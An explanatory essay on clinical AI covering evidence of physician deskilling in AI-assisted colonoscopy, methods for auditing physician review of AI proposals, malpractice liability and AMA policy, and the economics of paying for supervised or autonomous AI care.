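The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then turned it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare how the same physicians performed without AI before and after they started using it.

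The 19 physicians had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work alone might have left physicians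 tired or hurried, so they found fewer adenomas. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the physicians might just have changed their habits.

The drops were largest at the two centres that had previously found the most adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also had no record of how long the physicians spent looking at the bowel, which would have helped distinguish haste from lost skill.

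The results with AI switched on raise a further doubt, because physicians using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. AI usually raises detection, so a change in the patients or the workload may have lowered the rate both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with physicians whose unaided work AI had already harmed. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

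It is also unclear how much the lost detections would matter to patients. Advanced adenomas are more likely than other adenomas to become cancer. The average number found hardly changed, but the physicians found so few that the study could have missed a real drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each physician worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the physicians found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

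| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish physicians were still using AI on other days. A physician who expects the AI back tomorrow might look less carefully today but recover once it is removed permanently. If so, a hospital that uses AI permanently should give the loss in the Polish study more weight than the Norwegian result.

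The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss of skill either. The less experienced physicians were still learning, so more than a year of practice could have hidden some decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. AI made no significant difference to the experienced group even while they used it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline, but time and practice make that result hard to interpret too.

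An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, still calls the Polish study the only direct evidence on the question, although the Norwegian trial had appeared in June. Together, the studies make a temporary loss of skill plausible but don't establish that it lasts. None of them measured whether physicians became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, the skill physician review depends on.

### Keeping the skill

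The Polish centres were already using the most obvious remedy, regular practice without AI. After AI arrived, their physicians still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet detection fell on those days. Either the drop had another cause or practice alone was not enough to prevent it. The physicians might have done better with prompt feedback on what they had missed. The study had no group that used AI for every patient, so it can't show whether the unaided days at least limited the loss.

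A hospital could instead withdraw the AI for months at a time. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to think that physicians keep or regain their skills during these breaks. But if the AI helps less experienced physicians find growths, as it did in that trial, some patients will go home during each break with growths that the AI would have caught. The hospital could find some of these growths by having a colleague with AI check the recordings afterwards, although the Norwegian trial did not include such checks.

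Another proposal is to train physicians thoroughly before they use AI. This makes sense for trainees who would otherwise never learn to read a scan alone, but the little direct evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians who had learned colonoscopy with AI to physicians who had learned without it. Those who had learned with AI later scored better on measures of quality, but the study included only six physicians, so one or two unusually good ones could account for the difference.

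*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports a similar result for surgical trainees who practised stitching kidney tissue. An AI showed some of them the path an expert's needle would take, and that group still did better than the others in three sessions without guidance. In both studies the AI acted as a teacher. A trainee who copies the AI's diagnosis to clear a queue may learn much less than one who follows its demonstration and then must repeat the task alone.

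Budzyń and colleagues propose crossover trials, in which each physician would work with and without AI in random order. They also suggest testing ways to make physicians think before accepting advice, such as recording their own answer first. Until researchers run such trials, a hospital can at least test its physicians without AI before introducing it and every six months afterwards. It would then notice a decline while it still had skilled physicians to retrain the others.

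### Auditing the review

A hospital can audit physician review by measuring how often physicians override the AI, how long they spend on each case, and how many known errors they catch. The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. The table shows two hospitals with 1,000 proposals each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals from the AI | 20 | 200 |
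| Wrong proposals that physicians correct | 18 | 18 |
| Right proposals that physicians spoil | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 184 |

The override rate is 2% at both hospitals, but physicians catch 90% of the AI's mistakes at A and 9% at B. A low rate may mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A high rate is also inconclusive, as the physicians who edited AMIE's notes showed. The rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 6% to 1% in a month with no new model, or if one physician overrides the AI far less often than colleagues with similar patients, the hospital should find out why.

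Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows that no review happened. A longer time doesn't prove that one did, because a physician may leave a case open while she answers the phone. The hospital should therefore look at the shortest reviews instead of the average, and check whether the physician opened the evidence. If she approved the discharge of the man with chest pain without opening his heart tracing, the software can record that. It also matters how the hospital uses the times. Cigna put its physicians' speed on a scorecard. A hospital that rewards speed will get more of the reviews that its audit is supposed to catch.

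A hospital can directly measure how many AI mistakes its physicians catch only by testing them on errors it already knows about. It can take old cases whose right answers are now known and show physicians a mix of right and wrong AI proposals. The wrong ones should be errors the AI really made, because an invented error, such as a child's dose for an adult, may be too easy to spot. The hospital can place the test cases in the ordinary queue so that physicians don't take special care with them, as long as the software stops any order from reaching a real patient.

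Suppose physicians catch 20 of 50 errors. That is 40%, but another 50 might have given a different result. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of errors. With *p* = 0.40 and *n* = 50, the margin is 13.6 points, so the interval runs from about 26% to 54%. With 200 errors and the same share caught, it would run from about 33% to 47%.

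With the wider interval, it may be unclear whether review improves accuracy at all. Suppose the same physicians also turn 6 of 150 right proposals, or 4%, into wrong decisions. By the review formula, their review would improve accuracy if the AI is right less than about 91% of the time. But that threshold is about 87% if their true catch rate is 26%, and about 93% if it is 54%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, 50 test errors are therefore too few to show whether review helps or harms. And 50 errors shared among ten physicians give almost no information about any one of them.

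The hospital should repeat the test with every new model and run it at the speed physicians actually work. If physicians catch 20 of 50 errors with three minutes per case but only 5 with 18 seconds, the hospital knows that its quota makes them miss 15 more errors. Under California's AB 1979, which requires hospitals to take reasonable steps so that clinicians can use their own judgement, a regulator could reasonably ask to see both figures.

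## Settling who is liable and who is paid

A patient's lawyer could ask for those figures too. If the man with chest pain went home on an AI's advice and died, his widow could sue the physician who approved the discharge. To win a malpractice case, she would have to prove that the physician owed him care, fell short of the standard of care, and caused his death by doing so. If the hospital employed the physician, it would usually be liable too. Nobody can sue the AI itself, and suing its developer is harder than suing a physician.

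### How negligence law treats AI advice

A court judges a physician against usual practice, not simply by whether the AI was right. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues (JAMA, 2019) found that the risk of liability is greatest when a patient is harmed after the physician rejects AI advice that matches established guidelines or follows AI advice that departs from them. The table applies this reasoning to four cases.

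| Case | Who is exposed now | Who would be exposed if following AI became the standard of care |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI, and it is right | Hardly anyone, because the patient got the right care | Hardly anyone |
| She follows the AI, and it is wrong | The physician, if the advice departed from usual care; possibly the hospital and the developer | Mainly the developer and the hospital that chose the AI; the physician if the mistake was obvious |
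| She rejects the AI, and it is right | The physician, if the AI had recommended usual care; she has a good defence if she gave usual care herself | The physician, unless she had a good reason |
| She rejects the AI, and it is wrong | Hardly anyone, because she prevented the harm | Hardly anyone |

A physician is currently safest from liability if she gives usual care, whatever the AI recommends. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, warns that following an AI's advice against the standard of care can put a physician in legal jeopardy. The AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* suggests keeping to the established standard and using AI mostly to confirm or assist.

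If following the AI became the standard of care, a physician would be safest doing what it recommended. The licensing statute could still let her override it, but she would risk a malpractice suit each time she did so and turned out to be wrong, which could make that power too dangerous to use.

That change is probably some way off. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) expects that the standard of care may come to include AI, but in the AMA's 2026 physician survey the most common uses were summarising research and writing documentation, not choosing a diagnosis. Price and colleagues also expect courts to accept AI advice as a defence for departing from usual care well before they penalise physicians for rejecting it. In the period between those two changes, a physician might be fairly safe from liability whether she followed the AI or overruled it, which would support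 physician primacy better than the law before or after that period.

Jurors may consider how a physician responded to AI advice even before the standard of care changes. In an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), about 2,000 US adults judged a physician whose patient was harmed after she accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, they judged her less harshly if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient if she had rejected the advice and given standard care.

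Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73% did when an AI had detected the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% did, a drop from 56% that could be due to chance. Participants read a short summary alone, without a trial, a judge's instructions or other jurors to argue with. But the results suggest that a record of the AI's disagreement, which a hospital's software would normally keep, could hurt a physician in court.

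The table is a prediction, since Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits over AI. An insurer told The Hospitalist that existing malpractice cover should be adequate as long as a clinician it already insures remains involved. The physician Robert Pearl expects AI to reduce lawsuits by making physicians more accurate. He could be right about the total number of lawsuits even if overriding an AI becomes legally riskier.

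### Claims against the developer

In theory the widow could sue the developer for selling a defective product. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract that affirms the physician's authority can therefore protect the developer from liability for its own mistakes.

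Hospitals can try to negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover their losses if a patient sues. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities. The opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that a vendor could reasonably disclaim all liability when its software scheduled appointments, but not when the software writes a suicide risk assessment. The piece advises investors to ask founders how they divide liability between their platform and the clinician, because a founder with a good answer has thought about how the product might fail.

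Federal approval of a medical device can also protect its developer, because the doctrine of preemption bars some claims under state law. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2008 to devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most medical AI reaches the market by a quicker route, so fewer developers are protected than one might expect. In *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?*, Michelle Mello points out that a company that insists its software isn't a medical device gives up this protection. A developer that keeps a physician in the loop to avoid FDA review may therefore be easier to sue, unless its contract makes the physician responsible for the decision.

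Two federal proposals would make developers more accountable. Baker Donelson's *AI governance in health care* describes the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, or breaking an express promise about the product. A discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would also impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Under that draft, a hospital that substantially modified an AI could count as its developer. If the hospital and the original developer had both contributed to the harm, the patient could recover the full amount from either. A hospital that retrained a model on its own patients' records to make it more accurate for them might therefore take on a developer's liability.

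### What physicians say about the risk

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reports a study of 10 US physicians, many of them still in training. The physicians saw a mock patient record and imagined being in charge of the hospital patient's care and choosing a drug dose with an AI's help. The researchers asked what mistakes the computer and the physicians might make, but avoided asking directly about legal risk so as not to suggest answers.

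The physicians expected the AI to miss things that a record captures poorly, such as a physical examination or a patient's social problems. Some worried that it would lag behind new guidelines or rely on errors that staff had entered in the record. They also feared that they and their colleagues would default to the AI's answer in a busy hospital. They considered their own clinical judgement the best protection for patients and for themselves, but didn't know how a court might use their notes or the records of their use of the AI.

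For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a similar tool. The physicians thought it could help them care for patients and support colleagues, but said they would avoid its recommendations if they could not tell where their legal responsibility began and ended. Unclear liability could therefore keep even an accurate AI from helping patients.

Both studies are small, and they may not be independent. They come from the same Georgia Tech group and use much the same scenario. The 2026 paper also combines two rounds of interviews, so its 19 physicians may include the earlier 10. In both studies, physicians were predicting what they would do with an imaginary tool. But the AMA's larger survey supports the general concern, since physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would help them trust AI.

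Malpractice risk already changes how physicians practise. Mansi and Riedl cite research on defensive medicine, in which physicians order extra tests or refer patients elsewhere partly to protect themselves. This raises costs, and it is unclear whether it improves care. With AI, a physician might protect herself by following advice she doubts, or by ignoring the AI and writing a long note to explain why.

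### The AMA's proposed protection

The AMA's policy of November 2026 would protect physicians in both situations. According to NewsBreak, the AMA will seek laws that shield physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. Bettelheim adds that it also wants to protect physicians who use a product as intended when the product injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required physicians to use a particular AI would be responsible for harm from the AI's errors.

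Much of this follows from principles the AMA already held. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* describes an earlier policy that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI's risks and prevent the harm, and that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AMA also criticized indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

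The case for vendor liability is strong when a physician can't check what the AI relied on. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The developer or hospital could have made the software flag the missing result, but neither has much financial reason to do so unless it has to pay for the omission.

Protecting physicians who decline the AI's advice also makes sense, because if jurors punish physicians for disagreeing with a machine that proved right, physicians will learn to agree with it even when it is wrong. But the protection could cover some very bad decisions. Suppose the AI advises keeping the man with chest pain in hospital, the physician sends him home without looking at his heart tracing, and he dies. The AI was right, so his widow has no defective product to sue over. If the law also shields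 the physician for declining the advice, no one has to compensate the widow.

A legislature could avoid this with a narrower statute, under which rejecting an AI's advice would not by itself count as negligence. The widow could still try to prove that a reasonable physician would have looked at the tracing, and the AI's warning might be part of her evidence. A careful physician who disagreed with the AI would still have a defence. It is unclear from NewsBreak's short account whether the AMA wants the narrow or the broad protection, a difference that matters more to patients than anything else in the policy.

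Broad protection from liability would also weaken the argument that physicians should have the last word because they are accountable. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a panellist told physicians who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". If physicians want to overrule a more accurate AI without liability, a legislator can fairly ask why they should have that power.

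A new liability shield might do little to free physicians to disagree with AI or to make them careless. The research that Mansi and Riedl cite found that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, and that changing the law didn't change how much risk they felt. Medical boards would have to explain the shield well for it to have much effect.

### Blame without control

A company that wants to automate a decision may still have good reasons to keep a physician. According to epocrates' summary of the JAMA viewpoint, liability rules are based on the assumption that a human supervises the AI. The physician's malpractice insurance may cover the decision, and a contract like the one in Alabama can help protect the developer. The company may also prefer that a jury judge the physician, since Ezekiel Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive "death by human" a little more readily than death by machine.

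The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for an accident, even if she had little control over it, and so shield the technology and its makers.

A physician who approves 1,200 drafts a day fits the description. The hospital chose the AI, the developer decided what it displays, and a manager set a quota that leaves 18 seconds per case. If she approves a fatal discharge, the log will show her name and the evidence she didn't open. The public may take the log as proof that a physician was in charge.

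Holding a physician liable might be justified if it led her to demand more time. A physician who owns her practice can do that, but an employed physician who does may risk her job. The hospital can change the quota, so it should bear at least part of the liability for harm the quota causes. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that California has decided to hold hospitals and clinics responsible for how AI behaves in patient care. But AB 1979 itself specifies discipline only for physicians.

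The AMA's policy would apply to a hospital that makes physicians use a faulty AI. As reported, it doesn't mention a hospital that gives physicians too little time to check a good AI's output. The AMA could extend the principle so that whoever sets the pace of review shares liability for mistakes that a slower review would probably have caught.

### Paying for care without a clinician

US health insurance largely grew up around the services of licensed people. An insurer can't watch a consultation, so it relies on a licence as a check on quality and pays for the clinician's work. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses a formula that many private insurers copy in some form. Leaving out adjustments for local costs, it is:

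payment = (work + practice expense + malpractice) × conversion factor

The work value reflects a physician's time, skill and effort. The practice expense value covers costs such as staff and equipment, and the malpractice value helps pay for her liability insurance. The conversion factor, which turns the sum of the three values into dollars, is about $33.40 for most physicians in 2026. A hypothetical visit with values of 1.3 for work, 1.4 for practice expense and 0.1 for malpractice would earn 2.8 × $33.40, or about $94. If an AI conducted the visit alone, about $43 of that fee would pay for work that no physician did.

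According to epocrates, the JAMA viewpoint identifies insurers' lack of a payment category for care without a clinician as an obstacle to autonomous AI. There is at least one narrow exception: since 2021, Medicare has paid for an AI that examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and reports the result without a specialist reading them. The fee includes nothing for physician work, but it pays for a test, and a clinician still treats any disease the test finds.

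The AMA owns the set of billing codes that US insurers use, including the code for this test, and appoints the panel that decides on new ones. Physicians therefore have some influence over which AI services get a code, though Medicare and private insurers decide what to pay. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the AMA has supported payment for AI systems that comply with safety and privacy laws and make clinical work easier.

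For 2026, Medicare cut by 2.5% the work values of most services that physicians don't bill by time, reasoning that physicians become more efficient at them. Medicare didn't design the cut specifically for AI, but the same reasoning could lower fees further if AI makes physicians faster. Medicare also announced a ten-year trial called ACCESS, due to start in July 2026. It offers organisations regular payments for using technology to help manage conditions such as high blood pressure, and the full amount depends on patients' results instead of the number of visits. Each organisation must have a physician as clinical director, but the payment doesn't depend on the director seeing each patient.

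Paying for results removes much of the financial reason to have a physician handle every case. The AMA supports moving toward such payment, at least in general terms. According to TechTarget, the roadmap the AMA published with its August framework asks insurers to align payment with outcomes, but also asks for rules that support physician-led care. An organisation that met its blood-pressure targets with one physician for 20,000 patients would satisfy the payment rule, but the AMA might not consider its care physician-led.

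Some companies don't need an insurer's permission because they charge patients directly. Doctronic, for example, charged $4 for a prescription renewal at launch. A clinic that receives a fixed sum for each patient also doesn't need a billing code for AI care, and it keeps whatever it saves by using fewer physicians. The lack of a billing code therefore protects physicians mainly where insurers pay for each service separately.

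### What supervision costs

Suppose a physician who costs a clinic $240 an hour reviews AI proposals for six hours a day, for a daily cost of $1,440. The AI costs $2 per case, and an insurer pays the clinic $20 per case.

| Cases a day | Time for each | Cost per case | Clinic's daily surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 minutes | $38.00 | −$720 |
| 120 | 3 minutes | $14.00 | $720 |
| 360 | 1 minute | $6.00 | $5,040 |
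| 1,200 | 18 seconds | $3.20 | $20,160 |

The clinic loses money if the physician spends nine minutes on each case. It earns 28 times as much when the physician spends 18 seconds as when the physician spends three minutes. A manager who wants careful review has to justify the lower earnings every year. Competition makes this harder. A clinic that allows 18 seconds could accept $5 a case and still make a profit, while one that allows three minutes would lose $9 a case at that price. If the insurer can't tell the two kinds of review apart, it will probably choose the cheaper clinic.

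Malpractice liability should discourage fast reviews, but it may be too weak. Suppose the AI makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases, and the physician catches 40% of these errors in three minutes but only 10% in 18 seconds. Ignoring any correct proposals she changes for the worse, the faster review harms 0.3 more patients per 1,000 cases and saves the clinic $10,800. The clinic therefore gains financially unless each extra injury costs it more than $36,000 on average.

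A court might award far more than that to one family, but many injured patients never sue, and some never learn that anyone made a mistake. If one in 20 injured patients received $500,000, the average would be $25,000 per injured patient. At that average, the clinic would gain $3,300 per 1,000 cases by choosing the more dangerous pace, and it would gain more if the physician's own insurer paid the claims.

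An insurer or Medicare could change the calculation by paying for review only if the clinic showed that its physicians catch errors when working at their usual pace. In this example, three minutes of review costs $12 a case. That may be worth paying to decide whether someone with chest pain can go home, but not to renew a blood-pressure drug. Where tests show that review does more harm than good, paying for three minutes makes care worse, and paying for 18 seconds wouldn't solve that problem. The clinic would do better to let the AI decide, tell patients so, and share the liability with the developer, without putting a physician's name on decisions she didn't make.
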